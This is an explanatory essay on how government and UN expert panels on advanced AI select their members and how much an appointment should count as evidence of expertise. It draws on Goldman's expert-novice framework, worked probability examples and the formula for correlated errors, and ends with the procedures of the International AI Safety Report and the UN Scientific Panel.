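# Government-convened expert panels on advanced AI and how their members are chosen

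## What government expert panels on AI are, and what it means to confer expert status

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 people to its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the UN Scientific Panel), which will write a yearly assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied during an open call that lasted just over five weeks, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed the 40 members, and governments approved them by 117 votes to 2, as Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews. Under the terms of the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, members serve for three years, unpaid and in a personal capacity. Their appointment gave them the status of UN experts on AI, though some of the applicants who were not chosen may know just as much.

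Since 2023, governments have also commissioned an international report on AI safety, named people to comment on its drafts, and founded institutes that test AI models. Legislatures have called researchers and company heads to testify. The people chosen speak as experts where laws and treaties are developed, so it matters who chose them, by what procedure, and whether being chosen makes them any more likely to be right.

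Nearly all of these bodies deal with general-purpose AI. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines this as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and programming, rather than one specialised function. These models learn patterns from very large amounts of data instead of following rules that developers wrote in advance.

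Officials who want to regulate advanced AI face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly while evidence of harm accumulates slowly, so early rules may entrench measures that do not work, and late ones may leave people exposed. Few officials can assess the risks themselves, because training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, developers have an incentive to keep important information proprietary, and tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Governments therefore want someone else to assess the evidence for them, preferably someone independent of developers' funding.

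Relations between states are another reason to convene panels. Most countries have no company at the frontier of AI, and the UN presents its panel as a way to give every member state the same assessment at the same time. Advisers on such a panel must be acceptable to many governments as well as knowledgeable, and someone may have one quality without the other.

### What an appointment adds to a person

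To confer expert status is to officially mark a person as an expert for public purposes, by appointing, nominating or hiring them, or by inviting them to testify. This changes the person's standing but not their knowledge. After the vote on the UN panel, for example, newspapers could introduce its 40 members as the UN's experts.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes objective from reputational expertise. An objective expert holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones in a field than the vast majority of people do, and can use that knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. Objective experts must also know a substantial amount, so someone who merely avoids a few falsehoods that everybody else believes does not qualify. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an objective expert, whether or not that belief is correct.

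Expertise has to be defined before a reputation for expertise, because defining an expert as a "person regarded as an expert" would be circular. Thomas Grundmann also addresses this problem in his essay *Experts*. In *Expertise*, Goldman (2016) later began from experts' ability to help laypeople get answers to difficult questions, which is close to what a government wants from a panel. Someone may have that ability without a reputation for it.

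The most useful part of Goldman's 2001 paper for AI panels may be its distinction between a field's primary questions, which its researchers are trying to answer, and secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. Whether AI systems will escape human control in the next decade is a primary question, while which experiments bear on it and who finds them convincing are secondary questions. A person can master the secondary questions and still be badly wrong on the primary one, and Goldman calls such a person an expert only in a weak sense. The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research, and the UN Scientific Panel has a mandate to do the same, so both chiefly need secondary expertise. An outsider can check that expertise today by going through the literature, but nobody can yet check who is right on primary questions about the future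 of AI.

For example, if two doctors hired by opposing sides disagree about whether an accident caused a claimant's back pain, an American federal judge may appoint a third doctor to examine her. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, traces this power to the courts' inherent authority and to *Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The appointment immediately gives the third doctor a reputation in that courtroom without adding to what he knows about spines. The advisory committee's notes to the rule record the worry that such experts acquire an "aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled", and the rule lets the judge decide whether the jury learns who appointed the witness.

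The committee still supported the practice, expressing concern in its notes about parties who shop for experts and about the venality of some experts. Appointment by a judge can remove one reason for a doctor to shade his testimony, though it cannot make him more knowledgeable. Governments that look for advisers outside the AI companies rely on the same argument, which is fair but holds only where the appointee has no similar interest from another source.

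### Six ways of choosing

A selection rule is the written or customary procedure that decides who joins a body. Six are in use for AI:

- A chair's choice: Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and chair of the International AI Safety Report, assembles the team that writes it.
- Government nomination: more than 30 countries and international organisations name the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on that report's drafts.
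- An open call with balance criteria: the UN Scientific Panel weighed expertise together with discipline, region, gender and a country's level of development.
- A statutory call: the European Union's AI Act obliges the European Commission to recruit a scientific panel of independent experts.
- Hiring: the UK AI Security Institute employs researchers to test advanced models.
- Invitation to testify: a US Senate subcommittee invited Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus to a hearing in May 2023.

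Panels' rules differ on who judges whether someone counts as an expert. A chair who does research picks people whose papers he can assess. A ministry that fills a seat on an advisory panel may know the field much less well, and has its own interests.

Nomination also ties expert status to a seat, whose holder can change. In *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), Australia's Department of Industry named Professor Bronwyn Fox as the country's one representative on the Expert Advisory Panel for the first full Safety Report. By November of that year, Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, held the seat, according to the department's *Second key update* (2025).

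The table lists the main bodies. DSIT (2024), the British science ministry, published the interim edition of the Safety Report. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN supplied the report's advisory panel. The term given for the UN Scientific Panel comes from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN negotiations.

| Body | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| UN Advisory Body (the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI) | 2023 to 2024 | Temporary policy group; its final report proposed a scientific panel |
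| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned after the Bletchley summit of November 2023; interim edition 17 May 2024, first full edition 29 January 2025, second edition February 2026 | Assessment of general-purpose AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Founded November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute; present name since February 2025 | Tests models; houses part of the Safety Report's secretariat |
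| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Announced November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute; present name since June 2025 | Tests models |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | AI Act in force August 2024; call for applicants June 2025 | Advises on the Act's rules for general-purpose AI |
| UN Scientific Panel | Resolution 26 August 2025; term 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029; first meeting 3 March 2026 | Annual report, the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 |

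### The climate panel as a model

People who design such bodies usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the bureau of each working group selects authors from the nominees or from other experts known for their publications. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the bureaus chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet on its authors. The authors write the chapters, which go through several rounds of review. Government delegates then discuss the summary for policymakers line by line until they agree on it, consulting the authors, who ensure that every change is consistent with the underlying report. A second IPCC (2024) fact sheet calls this "approval". The full report receives only "acceptance", without line-by-line discussion, and any later substantive changes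 may only make it consistent with the summary. Governments care about the summary's wording because ministers' speeches and press coverage draw on it. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on these sessions, describes them as the last chance to shape the report.

The IPCC selected roughly one nominee in four, and the UN Scientific Panel about one applicant in 65. The UN panel's lower rate does not mean its selection was more rigorous, because anyone could apply to it, whereas someone had already nominated the IPCC's candidates.

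Neither of the two international AI assessments has copied the IPCC's approval session. The UN says that its AI panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval, and the experts who wrote the Safety Report had full discretion over the text. Speed is one consideration, since IPCC cycles take six to seven years, as Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, while the UN's AI panel must report every year. Skipping the session makes governments' endorsement weaker, because a government that has agreed to each line of a summary will find it awkward to disown one later. However, line-by-line approval also gives governments a chance to soften the text before they agree to it.

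### Being right and being accepted

Each of these bodies raises questions of epistemic weight and political legitimacy. Epistemic weight is how much an expert's statement should change a listener's confidence in a claim. Political legitimacy is acceptance by governments and publics that a body has the standing to advise them.

The weight an expert's statement deserves as evidence depends on how much likelier the expert is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a panel would call a risk serious in eight out of ten cases where the risk is serious, and in four out of ten where it is not. A reader who thought the risk equally likely to be serious or not should raise that estimate from 50% to about 67% after the panel's warning. If the panel would issue the warning equally often in both cases, the reader's estimate should not change, however distinguished the members are and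 however many governments voted for them. The votes add evidence only if the voters, or whoever drew up the list of candidates, could tell good judges of the subject from bad ones.

Governments grant legitimacy, Oweke writes, to institutions they see as responsive to their priorities and representative of diverse national contexts, whereas scientific credibility rests on rigorous method and the freedom to present evidence that governments would rather not hear. Heavy government involvement can therefore damage the science, while complete isolation from government can make the findings irrelevant to policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), reporting on a meeting of experts it held with an institute at Oxford, concluded that no single institution could satisfy all the requirements. Wide inclusion wins political support but makes a panel slower and its purpose less clear. Requiring peer-reviewed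 research improves rigour but excludes the most current information, which AI companies hold.

The two aims sometimes coincide. The IPCC mixes authors from different regions partly so that its reports are not biased towards one country's perspective and do not overlook questions that matter elsewhere, which concerns accuracy as much as fairness. The UN's limit of two members per nationality might work in the same way, but showing that it does would take evidence other than the General Assembly vote. The United States voted against the panel, for example, but that vote is not evidence of what the two members from the United States, out of 40, know.

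Some philosophers would dispute so clean a separation. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik argued in 2025 that a person has expert authority only if the non-expert public judges that person to be an expert, partly because the public has interests at stake in the expert's field. Watson (2025) raised three objections, including one about the lay public's ability to evaluate expert claims. Even if expert authority does depend on public judgment, the public's opinion of a forecaster does not determine whether a forecast about AI comes true. A minister deciding whether to believe a panel therefore needs evidence of its accuracy. To build a treaty on the panel's report, the minister also needs other governments to accept it, even if it is accurate.

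## When an appointment is evidence that someone is right

A minister who cannot follow the research on AI has to judge a panel by outward signs, and the appointment itself is the easiest one to see. Goldman's 2001 paper is about people in that position. It describes a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other, has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on, and must decide before she could learn enough to form any. The philosopher John Hardwig had held that such trust is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's are good. In the later *Expertise*, he still treated identifying the better expert as a harder problem than defining what an expert is.

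Goldman lists five sources for the novice's reasons: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who know the field (he calls them "meta-experts"), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments will not help a minister much on AI, because they rest mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can check. She might notice that one side always answers the other's objections while the other side rarely does. Goldman counts that as some evidence of superior knowledge, though a well-coached witness can give the same impression.

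An official appointment belongs with appraisals by meta-experts, such as academic degrees and professional accreditation, in which someone who knew the field examined a person and was satisfied. The comparison holds only if the appointers know the field, as university examiners do. If a ministry chooses members by the same prizes, job titles and press coverage that the minister could look up, she learns nothing new from its choice.

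Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone can later check some claims that only specialists can assess today. For example, if an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. If someone's claims repeatedly come true in this way, novices can conclude that she knows something they do not. The people she trains or vouches for inherit some of her credibility.

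This is probably the best argument for trusting panels that eminent AI researchers have chosen, but the successes that the public can verify in AI mostly show that researchers can build working systems. Nobody can be an expert on everything, as Grundmann notes, and knowing how to train a model is different from knowing whether it will disrupt labour markets or escape its operators' control. Few long-range predictions on those subjects can be tested yet, so researchers gain credibility as forecasters from the systems they have built, without much of a check on their forecasts.

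### A screen for 2,600 applicants

A hypothetical example can help show how much an appointment should raise a listener's confidence in someone. About 2,600 people applied to the UN Scientific Panel, and the other figures here are invented. Suppose that 260 of the applicants are strong, meaning that they are objective experts on the questions the panel will face. The screeners cannot see strength directly, so they pass 80% of the strong applicants and, by mistake, 10% of the rest.

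| | Applied | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 260 | 208 | 52 |
| Others | 2,340 | 234 | 2,106 |
| Total | 2,600 | 442 | 2,158 |

Of the 442 who pass, 208 are strong, or 47%. Before the screening, a listener should have given any one applicant a 10% chance of being strong, so passing is substantial evidence. A strong applicant is eight times as likely to pass as a weak one (80% against 10%), which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 8 to 9. Slightly more than half of those who pass are still not strong, because weak applicants outnumbered strong ones nine to one and a tenth of the weak ones passed.

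If half of the applicants had been strong, 89% of those who passed the same screen would be strong. A careful procedure that starts with an open call attracting thousands of applicants can therefore look worse than a casual one that starts with a short list of good people.

There are also only 40 seats. Suppose that the screeners fill them from the 442 by region, discipline and gender, and that these have nothing to do with strength. About 19 of the 40 members will be strong. The other 241 strong applicants will make up 9.4% of the 2,560 people without a seat. Someone who learns that a critic applied and was turned down should thus lower her estimate of the chance that he is strong only from 10% to 9.4%. Officials who dismiss a critic because he is not on the panel are making a much worse inference than officials who give some credit to a member because she is.

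### When the CVs are already public

The calculation assumes a listener who knows nothing about the applicants except that they applied, but many listeners know more. Suppose the screeners saw only CVs and passed everyone whose publication record met a certain standard, which 80% of the strong applicants and 10% of the others meet. A researcher who looks up an applicant and finds such a record should already think he is 47% likely to be strong. Hearing that he passed should not change her estimate, because everyone with that record passed, whether strong or weak.

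This does not depend on the simplicity of the rule. Screeners could weigh the CV in some complicated way, or add a lottery. As long as two people with the same CV have the same chance of appointment whether or not they are strong, the appointment adds nothing for someone who has read the CV. In symbols, if

P(appointed | strong, CV) = P(appointed | not strong, CV),

then

P(strong | appointed, CV) = P(strong | CV).

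Once a reader knows a panel member's CV, the appointment may add no evidence that the member is right. Statisticians say that the CV "screens off" the appointment. This can happen because panel members tend to have public credentials.

The result applies only to people who can judge a CV as well as the screeners can. A minister may not know which conferences are selective, or whether a highly cited paper was influential or merely notorious. She can learn from the appointment how people who do know judged the CV. The same appointment can therefore be good evidence for her and no evidence for a professor of computer science, without either being mistaken. This suggests that AI researchers will be less impressed by panel membership than officials are, and that researchers' indifference is no reason for officials to ignore it.

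For the appointment to be evidence for the professor too, the screeners would need information that she lacks. They could interview candidates, or take confidential references from people who had sat on committees with them, to find out whether a candidate ever changes his mind. They could ask each candidate to appraise a paper with a known flaw, or to forecast events that will be settled within a few months. Some screeners might know about work that a company or a security agency keeps secret. Suppose, again for illustration, that 70% of the strong candidates with good CVs pass this second stage and only 20% of the weak ones do. Passing then raises the probability that a candidate is strong from 47% to 76%, for the professor as well as for the minister. If the interviewers respond mainly to charm and pass both kinds at the same rate, the probability stays at 47%.

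Declarations of financial interest are another kind of private information, and they are relevant to Goldman's fourth source. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. This does not prove that funding biased the researchers, since companies may sponsor studies of drugs that they already expect to do well. But a listener would have been wise to ask who the sponsor was. Screeners who obtain declarations from every candidate, and reject some candidates because of them, know something about the rest that a published CV might not show.

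A listener also has to know that the screeners had such information and used it. Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, a teaching page on drawing estimates from experts, recommends choosing them by an explicit process with stated criteria. If a government publishes its criteria along with the names, outsiders can work out what an appointment adds to what they already know instead of guessing.

### Other things that appointers reward

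An appointment is weaker evidence that someone is right if appointers select mainly or entirely for reputation, nationality or agreeableness rather than strength. Each of these criteria weakens the evidence in a different way.

Reputation usually has some connection with expertise, so choosing famous people is better than choosing at random. But it also admits people who are famous for other reasons and misses strong people nobody has heard of. If 10% of applicants were strong, and selecting for fame passed 50% of them and 20% of the others, 22% of those who passed would be strong. Fame is also public, so a listener who already knows that a candidate is famous learns nothing more about the candidate's expertise from an appointment based on fame.

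If applicants' strength does not vary with nationality, selecting members by nationality makes an appointment weaker evidence that someone is right, but does not bias that evidence. Where strength does vary, the effects are more complicated, and the discussion of balance below covers them.

Agreeableness is a more serious problem because it is hard to separate from proper appraisal. On Goldman's account, certifiers pass a trainee who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who believes what they consider the basic facts of the field, so credentials rest on agreement with the certifiers. This does little harm in physics, where the basic facts have survived many tests that did not depend on the examiners' opinions. But many of the questions governments most want answered about advanced AI are unsettled, and the people best qualified to appoint others disagree about them. An appointer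 who has a view on whether AI could escape human control may, in good faith, regard people who share that view as sounder.

A listener can still learn from such a panel's report if she allows for the appointers' leaning. Suppose that officials who would like reassurance choose members who call a risk serious in only five out of ten cases where it is serious, and in one out of ten where it is not. A listener who thought the risk 50% likely to be serious should fall only to about 36% if this panel is reassuring, because its reassurance is often wrong. She should rise to 83% if it issues a warning, which carries more weight than one from a panel that raises alarms freely. In general, findings that the appointers would not have wanted deserve more credit.

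A layperson must then judge the appointers, their information and their leanings, which is a lot to ask. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* makes this objection in a general form. It accepts that criteria such as Goldman's help in choosing between experts, but denies that they can defeat scepticism about testimony, because applying them in enough depth to do so itself takes expertise. For panels, the objection seems partly right. A minister cannot tell whether an interviewer asked good technical questions, but she can find out whether there were interviews, who conducted them, and whether the interviewers had any stake in the outcome. She needs no expertise to understand those facts, and they will often be enough to show her that an appointment deserves little weight, though showing that it deserves a lot is harder.

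### Experts who answer to their appointers

In *What is the Problem with Experts?*, the sociologist and philosopher Stephen Turner (2001) describes two problems that expertise raises for democratic theory. Experts may create an inequality that turns rule by citizens into a sham. And a state that subsidises some experts' opinions and gives them special status may no longer be neutral in the public debate that is supposed to guide it.

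One reply, which Turner draws from the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of cognitive authority, is that the public remains the final judge because it can accept or reject what experts claim. Many claims to expertise fail to win acceptance. Experts who seem to escape this test are the difficult case. Tim Hayward, summarising a later version of Turner's scheme on the P2P Foundation wiki, sorts experts by their audiences. Almost everybody acknowledges physicists and doctors, while only members of a sect acknowledge its theologians. Other experts address the public with the backing of influential parties who want their opinions accepted, and some have officials with discretionary power as their audience. Turner still concluded that expertise and liberal democracy can in principle coexist.

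Turner is mainly concerned with legitimacy, but the concern also bears on accuracy. The public's acceptance of physicists is some evidence that physicists are right, because it rests partly on things that visibly work and that physicists' allies did not arrange. If an AI expert's main audience is the government that appointed him, its acceptance of his advice is not a separate test of whether he is right, because the government had already judged him worth listening to when it appointed him.

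Official status can also make errors last longer. In *Massive Error*, a commentary on the economist Roger Koppl's work on expert failure, Turner (2019) argues that experts who agree cannot expose an error they all share. Conditions for expert error are worst where there is a single buyer or seller of expert opinion, or where newcomers cannot enter the market. A government panel is not that closed, because applicants who failed to get a seat can still publish and several official bodies now assess AI. But the UN wants its panel to give all member states the same assessment, and if governments stopped consulting anyone else, fewer people would be in a position to correct a mistake in it.

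### How many opinions a panel of forty contains

Panels also claim authority from the number of experts who agree, and Goldman devotes much of his paper to when that number should count. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has heard him gains no further evidence by polling them.

Goldman shows this with likelihoods. Suppose expert X, like the panel in the earlier example, is twice as likely to warn of a risk if it is serious as if it is not, so his warning raises a listener's confidence that the risk is serious from 50% to 67%. Then a second expert, Y, gives the same warning. The combined evidence is X's ratio of 2 multiplied by a second ratio, which is the chance that Y warns if the risk is serious divided by the chance that he warns if it is not, given in both cases that X has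 warned. If Y reaches his view separately and is as reliable as X, the second ratio is also 2, and the listener's confidence should rise to 80%. If Y always copies X, both chances are 100%, the ratio is 1, and her confidence should stay at 67%. It should also stay there if Y copies X only 40% of the time, provided that he does so equally often whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

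Y's agreement can count as evidence even if he has considered X's reasons, as long as he has some chance of noticing when X is mistaken. For example, he can look for objections that X missed and agree because they fail. The General Assembly's votes for the UN Scientific Panel may not meet this condition. If most governments would have approved any respectable list, their votes add no evidence of the members' competence beyond the Secretary-General's choice.

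Members of a real panel fall somewhere between the guru's followers and complete strangers, and statistics has a standard way to measure where. Suppose that each of n members estimates the same quantity, such as the share of jobs that AI will automate by some date. A member's error is her estimate minus the true value. Assume that errors average zero over many questions, all have the same variance σ², and have the same correlation ρ between any two members. When ρ is 0, one member's error does not help predict another's, and when ρ is 1, all members miss by the same amount in the same direction. ρ measures the correlation between members' errors, not their opinions, because two good experts will usually agree just by both being close to the truth.

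Now average the n estimates. The variance of a sum is made up of the n individual variances, each σ², and the n(n−1) covariances between different members, each ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

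m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

A panel of 40 is worth about eight independent opinions if the correlation between members' errors, ρ, is 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3. Enlarging the panel soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent opinions, m, can never exceed 1/ρ. Averaging cancels the part of each error that is peculiar to one member, but not the part that all members share.

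A chair may pick like-minded writers without favouritism. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, points out that scientists judge the authority of their peers partly by comparing the peers' opinions with their own. A chair who does so will think well of people who trust the same methods and find the same papers convincing, and those people will tend to share his mistakes.

Choosing this way can also raise the quality of individual members, which counteracts the harm from correlated errors. Suppose the chair's picks have error variances 30% lower than those of a mixed panel, but their errors have correlations of 0.3 instead of 0.1. With 40 members, the variance of the panel's average error is 0.22σ² for the chosen panel and 0.12σ² for the mixed one, where σ² is the error variance of a member of the mixed panel. The chosen panel is therefore less accurate, even though its members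 are individually better. To match the mixed panel at the same correlation, the chair's picks would need error variances 61% lower.

The formula fits some of a panel's work better than the rest. It assumes that members average their estimates, but panels also hold discussions, which can correct a mistake or spread it. Writers who divide a report into chapters do not average at all, so a given paragraph may depend on two or three people, however many names are on the cover. When the task is to survey the literature, one member who remembers a missing study can fill the gap, so 40 readers are useful even if their knowledge overlaps. Like-mindedness does the most harm on Goldman's primary questions, such as how likely a given catastrophe is, because no member can settle them by producing a document.

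### Balance and competence

Regional or gender quotas can lower a panel's quality, and the diversity they bring can make it wiser, depending on how many strong candidates each group has and whether the groups make different mistakes.

Balancing a panel's membership doesn't weaken it when every group has more strong candidates than seats and the screeners can identify them. In the illustration, 260 strong applicants compete for 40 places, more than six for each, so the selectors can choose among them for other reasons. But if one region has eight seats and only four strong applicants, at least four seats will go to weaker ones.

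When screening is imperfect, regional balance can lower a panel's quality even if every region has enough strong candidates to fill its seats. Suppose two regions have eight seats each, and the screen passes 80% of strong applicants and 10% of the others. The first region has 500 applicants, of whom 100 are strong. The screen passes 80 strong applicants and 40 others, so 67% of those who pass are strong. The second has 400 applicants, of whom only 10 are strong. The screen passes 8 strong applicants and 39 others, so 17% of those who pass are strong. If the final choice is made at random among those who passed, strong candidates will fill only one or two of the second region's seats on average. A closer look at that region's candidates, through interviews or work samples, can address this without giving up the seats. A listener who can read a member's CV should not mark that member down for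 her region, because the CV is better evidence than the regional average.

Balance helps by reducing ρ, the correlation among members' errors. If it lowers ρ from 0.3 to 0.2 on a 40-member panel, the effective number of opinions rises from 3.1 to 4.5. The panel's average then becomes more accurate unless the members' individual error variance rises by more than 44%, so a modest loss of individual quality would be worth accepting.

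But a quota lowers ρ only if the people it brings in have different evidence or make different assumptions about the question. Forty people from 40 countries who took their doctorates at the same few universities and read the same papers may make the same mistakes when they estimate how fast models will improve. They are more likely to differ usefully on how AI affects workers in their own countries, or how well models perform in their own languages, because some of them will have seen things the others have not. Goldman mentions feminist epistemologists' argument that a community which excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some kinds of evidence, or fail to see why it matters. On technical questions, a mix of disciplines may help more than a mix of nationalities, and Penn State's guidance recommends including experts from different disciplines.

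Some advocates make a much stronger claim for diversity, based on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They modelled problem solvers searching for the best of many possible solutions. Each solver has a fixed search method and stops when that method cannot find anything better. In a group, the others then continue from that point. The model assumes that no solver can always find the best solution alone, but that whenever the group has not reached it, at least one kind of solver in the population can find something better. Hong and Page proved that, under their assumptions and with a large enough pool, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. They found the same pattern in computer simulations. People often summarise the result as "diversity trumps ability".

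The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the paper in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She showed that the theorem fails as stated and needs an extra assumption. With that assumption, it has very little content. In a large enough pool, the "best individuals" are all copies of the single best solver, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random group is large enough to include every kind of solver, so it never gets stuck. She argued that the simulations illustrate the known usefulness of randomness in a search, and that nothing in the paper bears on diversity among actual people.

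Thompson's criticism seems decisive against using the theorem to defend any particular quota. It does not affect the formula for correlated errors, which needs only the arithmetic above and also implies that copies of one excellent person are a poor use of 40 seats. Hong and Page's model also differs from a panel on AI in that its solvers know at once when they have found a better solution, so the group can always adopt the best suggestion. If one panel member gives a 2% chance of disaster and another gives 30%, their colleagues have no such way to tell which estimate is more accurate, and a dissenter who is right may lose the argument.

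All this depends on the pass rates and on ρ, which argument alone cannot establish. The 80% and 10% in the screening example were assumptions, as were the values of ρ. To measure the pass rates, somebody would have to put the same questions, with answers that later become known, to both members and rejected applicants. Measuring ρ requires each member's own answers, which a panel that publishes only a single agreed text does not provide. A panel of 40 is equivalent to nearly 14 independent experts if ρ is 0.05, but only about two if ρ is 0.5.

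## How the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations choose their experts

How much we can learn from an expert's appointment depends on who made it, from which candidates, and by what criteria. Much of this is public for the two international assessments of AI. The UK government gave one scientist the final say over the International AI Safety Report, including who writes it. Three bodies reviewed applicants for the UN's Scientific Panel before the Secretary-General drew up his list, and member states had spent eight months negotiating how much of the process governments should control.

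### One scientist with the last word

The UK originally commissioned the Safety Report and, according to the government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), chose Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The page mentions his Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and his seat on a scientific board that advises the UN. It does not explain how the government chose him or whom else it considered.

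The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), published on 1 February, sets out the report's rules in 33 short paragraphs. The chair has final authority over the report's scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, including the wording of the published version. He also appoints the senior advisers who guide the writers. He must look for a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise, and the overall process must include experts with a breadth of views. But the rules set no quotas by country, gender or employer, don't provide for a public call for applicants, and don't require anyone to confirm his choices.

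Letting the chair choose the writers suits a report that has to keep up with a fast-moving field, though he may pick like-minded people without meaning to. He can also recruit people who disagree with him, which the rules encourage without requiring a set number. The main check on the chair is that the contributors' names are public, so outsiders can see whom he chose and ask who is missing.

Governments choose only the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel began with 32 nominees, and the rules set no qualifications for them. The UK government's press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* names Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, as Japan's nominee. It also names Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, and Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology. Such people may be excellent judges of the evidence, but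 a nomination shows only that a government or organisation wanted them on the panel.

The panel must meet at least twice while the writers work on a report, but it cannot approve or block anything. In the press release, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules only allowed them to comment on it.

Governments can also stop taking part. The United States had a nominee in 2024 but is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues list in the 2026 edition of the report. For that edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one person, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a notice on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

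The secretariat does more than administrative work. Its staff lead the formation of the advisory panel, advise the chair on whom to recruit as writers, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. All its staff for the 2026 edition came from the government that commissioned the report or the chair's own institute, with nine from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The chair can overrule them, but he may often first learn of an objection from their summary.

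### What happens when a nominee disagrees

The rules include a procedure for disputes with the advisory panel. If a country's nominee thinks a draft exaggerates the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, the chair and the secretariat must first try to reach consensus within the panel. If meetings do not produce one, the chair decides what the report will say. The panel then receives a near-final version, and a nominee who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix.

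Under this procedure the nominee cannot remove the passage but can have the objection published without the chair's consent. That seems better than giving governments a veto, because readers can see both the scientists' finding and a government nominee's doubts about it. Nominees must also object in public, which may discourage weak objections.

Only members of the advisory panel, whom governments nominate, have the right to record their disagreement in a footnote. Writers and senior advisers have the most detailed knowledge of the chapters but less formal protection if they disagree with the chair. They must rely on a general principle that reports should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and the chair has the final say on whether a draft does so.

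### Rules written for the first edition

It is unclear whether these rules still applied when Bengio's team wrote the 2026 edition. They cover only the interim and full versions of the first report, and the document setting them out recommends a review and update before any further report. In October 2025, when work on the second edition was well under way, the government's page still presented the original rules as a description of how the report works. The only change it had recorded since 2024 was a new list of panel members in July 2025. The team may have kept following the rules by custom.

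The 2024 rules give the chair alone the final decision on the report's content. Bengio and colleagues write that the chair still has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, but that the writing team, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion over its content". The difference may be only one of phrasing, or the writers may have gained power. The published documents don't show who would have prevailed if the chair and a lead writer had disagreed about a sentence in 2026.

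Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition of the report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, after what he calls extensive consultation. It leaves out subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. The narrower scope changes whose knowledge is relevant. A privacy lawyer, for example, had a stronger case for contributing in 2025 than in 2026.

Outside specialists also read early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from civil society and industry then read a combined version. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, whose products the report assesses. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

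The 2024 principles call for transparency about the interests of everyone who contributes. The 2026 edition lists each contributor's affiliation but has no section for declarations of interest. An affiliation does not show consulting fees, shares or the source of a research grant. Two of the writers, one of them a lead writer, are listed only as "Independent", which tells a reader even less. The secretariat may hold fuller declarations in private, but readers who cannot see them can make little use of Goldman's advice to weigh experts' interests.

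### The UN's first group of advisers

The UN's work on AI began in 2023, when Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI to examine international cooperation on governing the technology and advise him. Its members spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international discussion, according to Minkara (2026) of the UN's information centre in Washington. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed the scientific panel and a global dialogue open to all governments. In September 2024, member states agreed to create both as part of the Global Digital Compact.

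Guterres later told the new panel's members that the Advisory Body's work was policy-oriented and theirs was scientific (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This difference affects which qualifications count, since an experienced diplomat may have more to offer a group that drafts recommendations than one that surveys research. The Secretary-General set up the Advisory Body, whereas the General Assembly established the Scientific Panel by resolution, so governments could bargain over who would choose its members.

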